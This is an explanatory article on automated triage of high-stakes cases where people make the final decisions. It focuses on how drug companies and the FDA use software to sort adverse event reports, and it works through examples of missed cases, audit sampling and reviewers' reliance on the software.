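# Automated triage with human final decisions in high-stakes case processing

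## What automated triage does and where the human decides

In automated triage, software sorts incoming cases by urgency, relevance or risk before anyone decides their outcome. Organisations adopt it when they receive more cases than their staff can read. Drug companies and medicines regulators sort reports of suspected side effects this way, banks sort warnings about unusual payments, and insurers and public agencies sort claims, applications and referrals. These organisations typically say that a person makes the final decision, which settles the case. For example, an investigator reports a customer to the authorities, or a doctor denies a claim.

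The statement that humans make the final decisions can be accurate and still leave out most cases, because people can decide only the cases that reach them, and the software often determines which ones do. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists as a common mistake the belief that no automated decision takes place as long as a human supervises the system.

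### From intake to audit

The process usually has seven steps: intake, data extraction, scoring, routing, human review, final decision, and audit. Not every organisation separates all seven. Whitmore (2026), a former financial crime director at the British bank NatWest, describes the process in banks as four steps: input, gathering and analysing data, decision, and output.

At intake a case enters the system. In a bank the case is often an alert, a warning from monitoring or screening software that a transaction or customer may need review, so one program has already made a selection before triage starts. In drug safety it is an individual case safety report, which describes a suspected adverse reaction to a medicine in one patient. People send most such reports voluntarily, and reporting habits differ between organisations and over time, as the Council for International Organizations of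 Medical Sciences, a Geneva body that publishes guidance on drug safety, notes in CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). (Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm.)

Software then turns the raw material into fields that it can compare. For a side-effect report, it finds the medicine, the reaction and the patient in free text and translates the reporter's words into codes from a standard medical dictionary, though more than one code may fit the same words. For a bank alert, it gathers data on the customer, the transactions and the other parties to them. An omission at this stage is hard to repair later. If the extraction step drops the sentence in which a patient mentions a hospital stay, the scoring step uses a milder version of the case, and so does any reviewer who sees only the extracted summary.

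Next, a statistical model or a set of rules gives each case a score or a label, such as "serious" or "non-serious". The EDPS counts systems of fixed rules as automated decision-making alongside machine learning. Where the system uses scores, cases above a threshold count as high risk. A lower threshold catches more of the cases that need action but also flags more that do not. CIOMS advises setting the balance by weighing the harm from missed cases against the harm from false alarms. Someone therefore has to judge how many missed cases are acceptable, and that judgement applies to every case that follows.

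The software uses the score to route the case. It may send the case to a specialist, move it up or down a queue, or close it. Designers can also have it pass cases to a person when the model is uncertain, but the EDPS warns against assuming that this happens automatically. A system may detect high uncertainty and still continue processing the case if nobody has built a way to hand it over.

Human review often has several levels. In Whitmore's account, bank staff at levels 1 and 2 gather data and decide whether to close an alert or pass it on, and level 3 investigators examine the rest in depth and make the final decision. Not all firms use the lower levels, and some may instead use "auto triage", in which machine-learning models close the obvious false positives (alerts that needed no action). These models make the same kind of decision that junior employees make at other firms.

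In a bank, the final decision is whether to file a suspicious activity report, which tells the authorities that the bank suspects money laundering or another crime. The standard is suspicion, well short of proof, and an individual judges whether a case meets it. The last stage is audit, in which someone checks all or a sample of the finished cases against what the outcome should have been. Auditors can assess the reviewers' work from the cases they reviewed, but can find what the software missed only by checking cases it closed.

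### Filters and rankings

A triage step can filter cases or rank them. A filter closes some cases without a person reading them. A ranking orders or labels the cases, and people still read all of them.

A US rule on software for medical scans describes triage that does little more than rank cases. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines "radiological computer aided triage and notification software" as a product that notifies clinicians of time-sensitive images. It "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the ordinary reading process remains the default for every case. Manufacturers must show that the triage is effective, for example by showing that it shortens the time to review. If the software misses an urgent scan, a radiologist still reads it, though the delay can be serious for the patient.

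When a filter closes a case, its output is the final decision, whatever the organisation calls it. The reviewers never see the case, so their skill makes no difference to it. A person looks at it only if an auditor happens to sample it, or if someone outside the organisation complains or sends new information.

This difference affects where to set the threshold. CIOMS gives the example of software that looks for duplicate reports of the same event. An organisation may set the software to flag more pairs of reports if a person will review each pair, and fewer if the software will remove suspected duplicates automatically.

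A ranking can become a filter without any change to the software if people stop properly reviewing the low-ranked cases. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found signs of this among employers that use automated recruitment tools. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who can see each candidate's answers and a score of red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button. It also doesn't count the work of staff who helped to configure the scoring, because they did that long before any decision about a particular person. The ICO says human involvement has to reach every candidate, "not just those who score highly". It also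 cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

A ranking can itself be a decision when the order is a large part of the outcome. The ICO's *What is ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making dated 31 March 2026, gives the example of hospital software that sorts arriving patients into urgency categories. The regulator treats that triage as an automated decision if no human is meaningfully involved. Every patient may eventually see a doctor, but for some, their place in the queue is most of what matters. This guidance is not yet final, as the ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, still lists the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

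### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three approaches to human oversight, and CIOMS uses the same terms for drug safety. Human-in-the-loop means a person can intervene in every decision. Human-on-the-loop means the system decides and a person monitors it, usually by checking samples; the CIOMS definition also includes human work on the system's design. Human-in-command means people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and can decide whether, when and how to use it. The boundaries between these terms vary by source.

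One process can contain all three. When a filter comes before human review, the reviewers are in the loop for the cases it forwards. For the cases it closes, people are at best on the loop, through audit. The managers who installed the filter, and who could remove it, are in command. The term "human-in-the-loop" describes only how the forwarded cases are handled, and these may be a minority of the caseload.

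Even there, the term refers to what a person is able to do. The ICO goes further and requires the human to have the authority, discretion and competence to alter the decision, and to give it real consideration before it takes effect. The EDPS similarly considers a process in effect automated when reviewers accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, and the paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under this kind of influence. Reviewers may go along because they feel unqualified to challenge the system or fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct.

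### A worked example

In this invented example, an organisation receives 10,000 cases, of which 200 need action. Its filter has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing action that a step catches, here 190 of the 200. The filter misses the other 10, which are called false negatives. Specificity is the share of cases needing no action that a step correctly leaves unflagged, here 7,840 of 9,800. The filter wrongly flags the other 1,960, which are called false positives.

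| | Needed action | Needed no action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded to reviewers | 190 | 1,960 | 2,150 |
| Closed unread | 10 | 7,840 | 7,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The two measures are more informative than overall accuracy, which is misleading when the cases that matter are rare. This filter sorts 8,030 of the 10,000 cases correctly, or about 80%. A filter that closed every case would sort 98% of them correctly but miss every case that matters.

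Reviewers now read the 2,150 forwarded cases and recognise 90% of those that need action, which is 171 cases. The sensitivity of the whole process is the product of the two rates, 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so it catches 85.5% of the cases that needed action. Of the 29 it misses, the reviewers missed 19 and the filter closed 10. Better reviewers could find some of the 19. Perfect reviewers would still find only 190 cases, because the sensitivity of the whole process cannot exceed the filter's.

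The filter cuts the reading by more than three quarters. About one in eleven of the cases it passes to reviewers needs action, compared with one in fifty at intake.

The organisation could instead use the software to rank cases. The software would label the 7,850 cases "low risk" rather than close them, and reviewers would read those too. If reviewers caught 60% of the true cases among them, or 6 of the 10, the total caught would rise to 177, or 88.5% of all true cases.

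Two effects are likely to make the catch rate in that pile lower than the 90% in the other. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. A reviewer who opens a file marked "low risk" may read it less closely, or may notice a worrying detail and trust the label anyway. The second is the low prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Only one file in 785 in the low-risk pile needs action, so a reviewer could read for days without finding one. The same effect makes a very good system's occasional errors hard to spot, so CIOMS suggests that such systems may need their own monitoring strategies. Experiments have measured how much reviewers over-rely on software, but the 60% here is only an assumption.

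Reviewers read 7,850 more files to find the six extra cases, or about 1,300 files for each. That may be worthwhile if a missed case means an undetected danger from a medicine, and hard to justify if it means a small overpayment. The gain also depends on reviewers still catching 90% of the true cases in the high-risk pile when they have more than four times as much to read. If the extra load pushed that rate below about 87%, reviewers would find fewer cases with the ranking than with the filter.

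Suppose the filter's threshold were lowered, raising sensitivity to 99% and cutting specificity to 60%. The filter would forward 4,118 cases, and reviewers who still caught 90% would find about 178 of the 200, slightly more than under the ranking and with less than half the reading. Which design is better depends on how the software's missed cases trade off against its false alarms and on how reviewers behave under a heavy workload. An organisation has to measure both on its own cases.

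### What an audit of the closed cases can find

Measuring the filter's misses is harder than it sounds. In the original design the filter has closed 7,850 cases, and the organisation does not know that 10 of them needed action. It draws 500 of the closed cases at random and gives them to an expert who, for simplicity, never makes a mistake. Each missed case has a chance of 500 in 7,850, or about 6.4%, of landing in the sample. The chance that all ten stay out of it is

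(7,350 / 7,850) × (7,349 / 7,849) × … × (7,341 / 7,841) ≈ 0.52.

So the audit has about a 52% chance of finding none of the ten misses. If the expert recognised only 60% of the misses that came up, as the reviewers did, that chance would rise to about 68%.

A clean audit is weak evidence, because a much worse filter could also produce one. If the filter had closed 45 cases that needed action and forwarded the same 190, its sensitivity would be about 81%, but an audit of 500 closed files would still find none of them about one time in twenty. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the original ten, the expert would have to read about 2,030 closed files. That is nearly as many files as the reviewers read, and it would use up much of the labour that the filter saved.

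CIOMS describes the same difficulty in testing drug safety software, where random samples often contain too few true cases. Checking only the flagged cases is easier and shows how many flags were correct, but not how many true cases the software missed. An auditor could instead pick closed cases that look suspicious, such as those just below the threshold. This should find more misses per hour of reading, but it can also make the filter look better than it is, because the true cases that are hardest to recognise are less likely to be sampled.

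If an audit finds that the filter has missed cases, the organisation can temporarily stop relying on it. For example, if software that sorts side-effect reports has overlooked serious ones, CIOMS suggests that people could review every report it labelled "non-serious" until they have understood and dealt with the fault.

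## How drug companies sort incoming adverse event reports

A drug company has to collect reports of suspected side effects for as long as it sells a medicine. The reports come from patients, doctors and pharmacists, from clinical trials and patient support programmes, and from scientific articles and social media. Pfizer's safety department processed about 1.4 million adverse events in 2019, according to Breakthroughs' *AI in Drug Safety*, which expected volumes across the industry to grow by 20% a year. (An adverse event is a harmful event that follows the use of a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it.)

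Handling one report takes many judgements. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance*, from the UK's Faculty of Pharmaceutical Medicine, cites a count by Mockute and colleagues of 51 decision points where a company could apply AI. Most are minor, but a few determine whether and how soon a regulator learns of the case.

### One report, step by step

Suppose a pharmacist emails a company about a 58-year-old woman who fainted a week after starting its blood-pressure tablet. Near the end of the long email, the pharmacist mentions that the woman spent two nights in hospital.

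The company must first establish whether the email counts as a report. *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, by Ball and Dal Pan (2022) of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the four elements that make a report valid: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product. When all four are present, the company must prepare an individual case safety report. The email has all four, since "identifiable" does not mean named, and an age and sex are enough to show that a real patient exists.

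If the software that checks validity finds no adverse reaction in a message, it may filter the message out before any safety specialist reads it. Ball and Dal Pan want people to review the software's output at this point, both to catch true adverse events it missed and to keep out events that don't qualify. Catching missed events means reading messages that the software rejected.

The company then checks for duplicates, since the woman and her doctor may also report the same faint. If it misses a match, one case looks like two or three, and if it mistakenly merges reports about two different patients, it loses a real case.

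Staff or software then code the pharmacist's words in MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary. "Fainted" becomes "syncope", but "passed out" might become either "syncope" or "loss of consciousness". Analysts later look for new dangers by counting how often a code occurs with a medicine, so using two codes for the same reaction splits the count.

The company now makes three assessments:

- **Seriousness** depends on what happened to the patient, under criteria set by law.
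- **Expectedness** depends on whether the medicine's prescribing information already lists the reaction.
- **Causality** is the likelihood that the medicine caused the event. Specialists consider the timing and other possible explanations, and mostly rely on overall judgement. In the US this assessment affects the reporting duty mainly for events in studies. When a doctor or patient reports an event unprompted, the rules treat the report itself as a suspicion.

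If a report is missing information, the company asks the reporter for it. At Bayer, the staff who evaluate a case list their questions, and a pharmacovigilance officer selects the relevant ones and may add others. *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* describes a trial in which Bayer's pharmacovigilance department used a version of GPT-4 Turbo, hosted by Bayer itself, for documentation.

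Finally, the company sends the report to regulators in a standard electronic format with fixed fields and a free-text narrative. Ball and Dal Pan say the narrative often holds valuable information that is missing from the fields.

### Seriousness and the reporting deadline

*LiSA*, a paper on software that searches medical literature for dangerous drug reactions, quotes the European Medicines Agency's definition of a "serious" event. An event is serious if it results in death, is life-threatening, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes persistent or significant disability, or is a birth defect. This differs from "severe", so a mild reaction is serious if it puts the patient in hospital, while a severe headache may be non-serious. Both US rules and European guidance also cover "important medical events", which meet none of these criteria but could lead to such an outcome without treatment.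 This category calls for medical judgement, while the others are mostly questions of fact.

The deadline depends largely on the seriousness label. For medicines on the market, the US rule is section 314.80 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the EU rule is Article 107 of Directive 2001/83/EC.

| Company's assessment | FDA, reaction in the US | EU database, reaction in the EU | EU database, reaction elsewhere |
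|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, not in prescribing information | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious, already in prescribing information | Next periodic report | 15 days | 15 days |
| Non-serious | Next periodic report | 90 days | No individual report due |

Companies file the US periodic reports quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that. Trials of unapproved medicines have shorter deadlines. *AI-Driven Drug Safety*, by the technology analyst firm GigaOm, puts the shortest at seven days, for life-threatening reactions.

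Suppose the extraction software misses the hospital stay in the pharmacist's email. The case is recorded as "syncope, recovered", and the next step labels it non-serious. The company received the email on 1 March, and the FDA approved the tablet several years ago, on 10 February. Because the prescribing information does not mention fainting, the report would be due at the FDA by 16 March if the case were correctly labelled serious. Instead, it goes into the annual report for the year ending the following 10 February, which the company has 60 days to file. The FDA may therefore first see the case in April of the next year, almost 13 months late.

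For a patient in the EU, the same mistake would move the deadline from 16 March to 30 May. For a patient in Brazil, it would remove the duty to send an individual report to either authority, because the US periodic reports also leave out non-serious reactions from abroad. The case would stay in the company's database and might appear in summary tables. In the US, wrongly labeling a reaction "expected" has the same effect as wrongly labeling it "non-serious", but the "expected" label does not affect the EU deadline.

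If a serious case is labeled non-serious, the company can correct the label if someone notices the error, which might happen when a hospital letter arrives or a reviewer reads the whole email. But companies commonly have a physician review the cases labeled serious and give the others a lighter check, so the error is less likely to be noticed.

Labelling every doubtful case as serious would avoid this mistake, but it would fill the 15-day queue, which already runs late, with cases that could have waited. Ball and Dal Pan warn of a similar problem with software that flags adverse events where there are none. It produces unnecessary reports, and this noise makes real dangers harder to detect. GigaOm cites a study of 1.6 million reports in which more than 10% missed the FDA's 15-day limit, including more than 40,000 that involved deaths. About 3% of reports were three to six months late, and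 another 3% were even later. Slow processing or wrong initial labels that staff later corrected may explain much of this delay.

### Early tests at Pfizer and Celgene

Most published tests of case-processing software give an F1 score. It combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the software's positive labels that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

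The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, is a poor guide to missed cases because it gives sensitivity and precision equal weight. Software with a sensitivity of 70% and a precision of 88% scores 0.78, and so does software with the two figures reversed. Out of 1,000 serious reports, the first would miss 300 and the second 120. Ball and Dal Pan use F1 to compare studies, but point out that sensitivity may matter more when the task is to find events that a company must report.

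*Innovation in Pharmacovigilance* (Schmider et al., 2018) describes a pilot at Pfizer. The company tested software from three commercial vendors at the same time, measuring how well each product extracted information from source documents and judged whether the case was valid. Marking up thousands of documents by hand would have been slow and expensive, so Pfizer used the fields that staff had already filled in for past cases in the safety database as the correct answers. This worked well enough to be useful, but staff may have filled in some fields after phoning the reporter, in which case the answer isn't in the document, and any past mistakes by staff also count as correct.

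Ball and Dal Pan report that F1 scores across the pilot's algorithms and tests ranged from 0.36 to 0.91. The highest was for identifying the reporter's occupation, and the lowest was for finding the sentence or sentences that described the adverse event, the part of the document that everything else depends on. *Innovation in Pharmacovigilance* concluded that the approach was feasible, and Pfizer used the scores to choose one vendor for the next phase. According to Breakthroughs, the tool that followed makes intake decisions such as whether a report is valid and whether the event was fatal or life-threatening.

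Celgene, another drug company, worked with IBM on neural networks to label adverse events by seriousness. They sampled 22,932 cases from more than 168,000 that Celgene had received in 2015 and 2016, and trained the networks on 26,256 documents from the sample. One network labelled each event as serious or non-serious. A second assigned serious events to a category, and a third highlighted the words that indicated seriousness so that a human reviewer could find them. A report counted as serious if any event in it was serious.

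On 2,716 test documents, the first network's accuracy was 92.9% for solicited reports, such as those from trials and patient programmes, 86.3% for medical literature, and 83.0% for reports that arrived after a medicine went on sale. The last figure means about one label in six was wrong, but it does not show how many of these errors were serious events labelled non-serious, which can delay a report by months. The second network had enough training data for only three categories, and its F1 scores were 0.777 for death, 0.789 for hospitalisation and 0.755 for important medical events.

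The network had trouble with long documents because it could not connect the adverse event to the words that made it serious, which were on average more than 500 words away. The pharmacist's email has the same structure, with the hospital stay near the end. Celgene responded with the highlighting network, which scored 0.899 on solicited reports and 0.752 on literature. Highlights speed up reading, but they may also make reviewers who rely on them less likely to notice a hospital stay that the software has failed to mark.

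The test was also easier than real intake in one respect, because people had already identified the adverse events and their MedDRA codes. In routine use, errors in those earlier steps would carry over into the seriousness label. Celgene's researchers concluded that a person would always need to confirm the label.

Causality assessment was also hard to automate. At Roche, a tool called MONARCSi matched the causality assessments of the company's safety professionals with an F1 score of 0.71. Ball and Dal Pan, who cite this result, judged in 2022 that full automation would need scores close to 1 and was unlikely in the near term.

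### What language models have changed

Those results are out of date. The Celgene networks were trained on one company's labelled cases, whereas a current large language model can answer questions about a report without such training.

Drug companies have to search scientific articles for adverse events involving their medicines. *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, published in DIA Global Forum in August 2026, describes a test at GSK of a commercially available model for this task. The GSK team gave the model abstracts and full articles, asked questions about each, such as whether the text contained a potential safety signal, and checked the answers. The model was 100% accurate in identifying reportable adverse events, pregnancy information and safety signals. All its summaries of abstracts were accurate, as were 84 of its 89 summaries of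 full articles (94%). The model had difficulty with complex tables. The test covered only text, so it did not show how the model would handle an adverse event that appears only in an image.

This is far better than the F1 of 0.36 in the Pfizer pilot, although scientific articles are tidier than emails from patients. The sample is also small. If the perfect score is based on 89 articles, a system with a true error rate of up to about 3.3% would still have at least a 5% chance of making no errors. Sensitivity is even less certain, because it is measured only on the articles that contain a reportable event.

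Another test from 2026 had more mixed results. *From Text to Signal*, a conference poster, reports that AI agents tagging the suspected drugs in published articles achieved an F1 of 0.80 on 50 test items. About 82% of the failures were in articles about several patients, where the agents did not capture every pairing of patient and drug, and each missing pair could be a missing case. The agents also merged two drugs given together into one entry and left out suspected drugs when the article only implied a connection.

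An average score would hide this pattern. The same agents could fail far less often at a company whose literature consists mostly of single-patient reports than at one whose medicines appear mainly in case series. CIOMS, whose first worked use case is data extraction for case processing with large language models, asks developers to test a system across different data sources, kinds of reporter, medicines and adverse events, and to identify when it performs badly.

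### What people still check

The scores above measure the software's output before anyone corrects it, but a company needs to know how many errors remain after correction. Ball and Dal Pan's standard is that people and software together should perform at least as well as people did alone.

Whether software improves the final entries depends partly on how many of its errors reviewers correct. Suppose that staff working unaided mislabel three of every 100 serious reports as non-serious, and that software mislabels five. If reviewers correct three of the software's five errors, two remain, one fewer than without the software. If they trust the software and correct only one, four remain, one more than without it. To measure the software's effect, a company would have to give staff the same reports with and without its labels, and compare both sets of final entries with the judgement of independent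 experts. Celgene's researchers called for user studies of their networks in live work, which their test on past documents could not replace.

Companies have gone furthest in automating tasks that follow fixed rules. Kjoersvik and Bate (2022), in *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*, report that rule-based systems are in routine use for duplicate checking and data quality review. When software extracts data from reports, a person more often does the final check. The AI Journal's *AI in Post Approval Drug Safety* (2026), an article from the research contractor PPD, recommends that trained staff review what the AI extracts and approve the final entries in the safety database. This recommendation comes from a company that sells such services, and it isn't evidence of how many errors the staff catch.

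Sampling falls between these two arrangements. Celgene's team used a manufacturing standard that sets how many errors an inspector may find in a sample before rejecting the whole batch. For routine use, Ball and Dal Pan suggest checking more where a wrong label could do more harm, for example by sampling a larger share of reports about medicines or reactions of particular concern. They would consider full automation only for software whose errors have no obvious pattern and resemble the disagreements between experts. The Celgene network would not have met that condition, because its failures on long documents were a clear pattern.

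Companies usually reserve medical assessment for a safety physician, who considers whether the account makes clinical sense and whether the medicine could be responsible. CIOMS places this step after data entry and quality review, when software may already have extracted, coded and labelled the case. In the example, a physician who sees only "syncope, recovered" could reasonably sign the case and miss the two nights in hospital described in the email.

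### Reactions without precedent

Companies collect these reports partly to discover dangers that nobody foresaw, but software of this kind learns from past reports. Kjoersvik and Bate, who work at the drug companies MSD and GSK, examine whether that purpose and that method conflict. They borrow the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who used it for events that are unpredictable, have extreme consequences and seem explicable in hindsight. In drug safety, they use it for an unexpected link between a medicine and a reaction, when the link greatly changes the medicine's balance of benefit and risk. They worry that software may treat the first signs of such a link as noise.

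They argue that the danger is real but manageable, first because a reaction can surprise doctors without looking unusual as data. Cisapride, a stomach medicine, turned out to disturb the heart's rhythm. The link seemed implausible at the time and some experts rejected it, but other drugs were well known to cause the same reaction, and it had its own code. Software would have had no special difficulty recording those reports. The number of reports naming cisapride was the surprise, and analysts could see that by counting.

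Practolol, a heart medicine, is a harder case because it caused a previously unknown syndrome that affected the eyes and skin and could scar the lining of the abdomen. No category for the syndrome existed, and the reports described it in non-specific terms. Kjoersvik and Bate conclude that companies must monitor their software for subtle changes in reporting patterns. With silicone breast implants, timely reports of suspected autoimmune-like illness did not reach the safety systems, a problem that no method of processing reports can fix.

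Some tools could distort or remove important evidence. A duplicate checker may treat a sudden cluster of similar reports as describing one patient when they are the first cases of a new reaction. A tool that corrects data errors may change an extreme dose that was real. Software that removes personal details may also delete useful information.

Kjoersvik and Bate also say that designers can build in safeguards. The software should give a confidence level for each prediction and be able to return "requires human review" instead of an answer. It should hand work back to people when incoming data drift from its training data. Developers can also run two independent methods side by side, and penalise the software more heavily during training for missing a rare event than for raising a false alarm.

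These safeguards are plausible, but the article argues for them without testing them on past cases. A confidence score helps only if it is low when the software is wrong. An early practolol report that mentioned only dry eyes or a rash would have looked like many earlier harmless reports, and software could have labelled it non-serious with high confidence. Monitoring for drift might have revealed the change, but only after enough patients had reported similar symptoms. Ball and Dal Pan suggest a separate set of rules to catch important reactions such as severe allergic reactions and drug-induced liver injury, but these rules would not cover a new syndrome.

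Kjoersvik and Bate also note that manual processing may not have handled unprecedented events well either. A tired employee can code a strange reaction as the nearest familiar one, just as software can. Both processes are imperfect, so a fair evaluation would compare them directly, for example by running the early reports of practolol or cisapride through each.

For a new reaction, extracting the patient's description accurately may matter more than labelling its seriousness correctly. A mislabelled report reaches the regulator late or not at all, but it stays in the company's database, where analysts can still count it with others. If the software replaces an odd description with a common code and nobody keeps or rereads the original words, later analysts can't tell that the reaction was unusual.

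## How drug regulators rank reports for human reviewers

The labels a company gives a report mostly determine when it reaches the regulator. The regulator must then decide whether the reports from all companies together show that a medicine causes a harm its prescribing information does not mention. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has spent more than a decade developing software to help its staff make that decision. Staff readily accepted a tool that finds duplicate reports, but resisted one that rates how likely the medicine is to have caused the reaction.

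### From two million reports to a case series

The FDA receives more than 2 million reports about drugs a year, or about 5,500 a day, according to *Official: FDA modernizing pharmacovigilance oversight with AI tools* (Eglovitch, 2024). Nearly 2 million come from drug companies. Members of the public send several hundred thousand more directly to the agency, says Robert Ball, deputy director of the FDA office that monitors marketed drugs, in the FDA's *The Need for Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance with Dr. Robert Ball*.

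On 11 March 2026 the FDA moved these reports from the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) to a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is a separate project from the agency's triage software. The FDA's launch announcement gives a larger figure, about 6 million reports a year, because it counts reports from seven databases, which also covered vaccines, medical devices, food, cosmetics, tobacco and animal products. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, so outsiders may read a report before anyone at the FDA has considered whether the medicine was responsible.

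FDA safety evaluators, most of whom have clinical training, rarely decide anything from a single report. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. An evaluator retrieves the reports that name a particular drug and reaction, checks them against a definition of the reaction, and removes duplicates. The evaluator then judges, for each remaining report, how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction. The reports kept after this assessment form a case series, which the evaluator compares with the drug's label, its known pharmacology, and statistics on how often the drug and the reaction appear together in the database. The FDA then makes the final decision on whether to change the prescribing information or even take the drug off the market.

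To judge whether a drug caused a reaction, evaluators look at the time between the first dose and the reaction, the patient's other medicines and illnesses, and the usual course of those illnesses. They also consider whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when the patient restarted the drug. Most of these details are in the free-text narrative, if the reporter included them.

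A handful of good reports can be enough to identify a drug's risk. After seeing only a few cases, safety experts concluded that natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, could lead to a brain infection. They based this on the fact that the infection was very rare, the drug could plausibly weaken the immune system, and the infectious agent was present. Losing two of those reports in triage would have done more damage than losing hundreds of vague reports of headaches.

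### The Information Visualization Platform

The number of adverse event reports makes it increasingly hard for evaluators to review each one in detail, according to the FDA's project summary for its Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP). Between September 2018 and December 2019, the agency and its academic partners built a prototype that combines these reports with product labels and medical literature.

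The first is a timeline, which software builds by extracting clinical events from the narrative and plotting them in order. For the woman who fainted a week after starting a blood-pressure tablet, an evaluator would ideally see the first dose, the faint and the two nights in hospital on one line, without searching a long email for them. The evaluator still makes the judgement, but any event the software fails to extract will be missing from the timeline.

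InfoViP also searches for duplicates by comparing the reports' fixed fields and narratives. Its third function is to classify reports as "assessable" or "unassessable", depending on whether they contain enough information to judge whether the drug caused the reaction. For example, a report is unassessable if it records only that a patient took a drug and felt ill, with no dates or medical history.

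An assessable report may show that something other than the drug caused the reaction. The project team therefore recommended sorting in two steps, first finding the reports with the poorest information and then picking out, from the rest, those most likely to describe a strong link between drug and reaction. Ball and Dal Pan report that the best algorithms for the first task achieved F1 scores above 0.80, and that algorithms for other parts of causality assessment did worse. The team found that adding features from the narratives and outside sources to the fixed fields improved the sorting.

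It is unclear how far InfoViP has entered routine use. Eglovitch reports Ball saying that his office launched it in 2022. But the HHS (2024) inventory of AI systems, which covers the FDA and the rest of the US health department, still listed it as in development. The entry, HHS's *Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) to Support Analysis of adverse event reports*, shows no implementation date and no authority to operate, the formal approval that a federal computer system needs. Perhaps evaluators were using it in pilots, which Ball and colleagues mention, before it had full approval. The inventory also classes InfoViP as neither "rights-impacting" nor "safety-impacting". That seems reasonable for a timeline, but less so for a classifier that could lead an evaluator to set a report aside.

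### What the evaluators accepted

In a six-month test, all the FDA's safety evaluators could try the duplicate finder on their own case series. Most of those who gave feedback said they were likely or very likely to use it and had medium to high confidence in its output. Several said it found duplicates they would have missed. One thought it had saved no time on their case series, and others described it as a second check on their own work. The test collected opinions and did not measure how many duplicates the tool overlooked. Other work at the FDA suggests that such tools can cut manual effort by up to 60%.

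Ball and colleagues attribute this acceptance partly to the task itself. An evaluator can check a suggested duplicate by reading the two reports side by side, and the software compares many of the details that evaluators compare by hand. A mistake about duplicates also matters less than one about causality.

The developers proposed that evaluators first read the reports that the software rated most likely to show a causal link. The evaluators saw little benefit in this because they would still have to assess every report in the series, which is the most laborious part of the job. Ranking helps with urgent medical scans because a patient may be harmed by waiting, but it helps much less when an evaluator draws a conclusion only after reading the whole series.

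The developers also offered the assessable/unassessable label by itself, which could have worked as a filter and saved some reading. Evaluators feared missing an important report that the software had misclassified, and asked to see the algorithm's components as well as the label. The FDA has nevertheless continued with the idea, and in 2024 Ball and colleagues wrote that it was applying machine learning to separate out reports very unlikely to help establish causality.

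Simple arithmetic supports the evaluators' fear. Suppose the filter keeps 80% of the informative reports, which is consistent with an F1 score of 0.80 but not implied by it. If a series contains five informative reports and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that it discards at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the series contains 200 informative reports, the filter discards about 40, but the remaining 160 will probably support the same conclusion. Ball and Dal Pan accordingly suggest using such a filter only where there are many reports of the same drug and reaction. They also describe setting the threshold so that the filter discards no informative reports, which would save less reading.

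Evaluators also doubted that software could do well at a task they find difficult themselves. In an earlier FDA study, three adjudicators rated how likely it was that the drug had caused the reaction in each report. The researchers then combined "certain", "probable" and "possible" into one group and "unlikely" and "unassessable" into another. All three adjudicators agreed on only 61% of the reports. With only two groups, exactly two of the three must have agreed on each remaining report, so any two adjudicators agreed, on average, on 0.61 + 0.39/3 = 74% of reports.

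That figure makes it hard to interpret the score of any software trained on such ratings. A program that matched one expert 74% of the time would do about as well as a colleague. But it might make different mistakes, including some no colleague would make, and no one could tell from the score alone.

### Which tasks are "computable"

In 2022, Ball and Dal Pan argued against full automation largely on grounds of accuracy, since the published F1 scores were well below 1. More fundamentally, they noted that nobody had described, precisely enough for a computer to follow, how an evaluator combines the evidence in a report.

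Four years later, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*, asked whether large language models had changed this. All four authors work at the FDA and one of them is Ball, so the paper is partly an update of the earlier view and should not count as independent support for it. They accept that much has changed, because one language model can now summarise a long narrative, extract facts from it and answer an evaluator's questions, where developers used to need a separate model for each task. According to HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, the FDA has been working on such a tool since December 2023 to let reviewers run their own queries on the vaccine reports. Wu and colleagues think purely manual processing may be ending, but they still want people to make the final decisions and still doubt that software can assess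 causality.

The two papers therefore reach similar conclusions, but the later one bases its conclusion more on the nature of the task than on the software's accuracy. It calls a task "computable" if people can break it into explicit steps that meet three conditions. The table applies these conditions to the two tasks that the FDA's evaluators judged so differently.

| Condition | Finding duplicates | Assessing causality |
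|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs are clearly defined | Two reports go in, and the answer is "same case" or "different cases" | The input includes outside knowledge of the drug and the disease, and the answer is a degree of likelihood |
| Each processing step is precise enough to trace | Compare patient, drug, reaction, dates and narrative | An expert weighs all the evidence together |
| People can check the output reliably | A person compares the two reports | Three experts agreed on 61% of reports |

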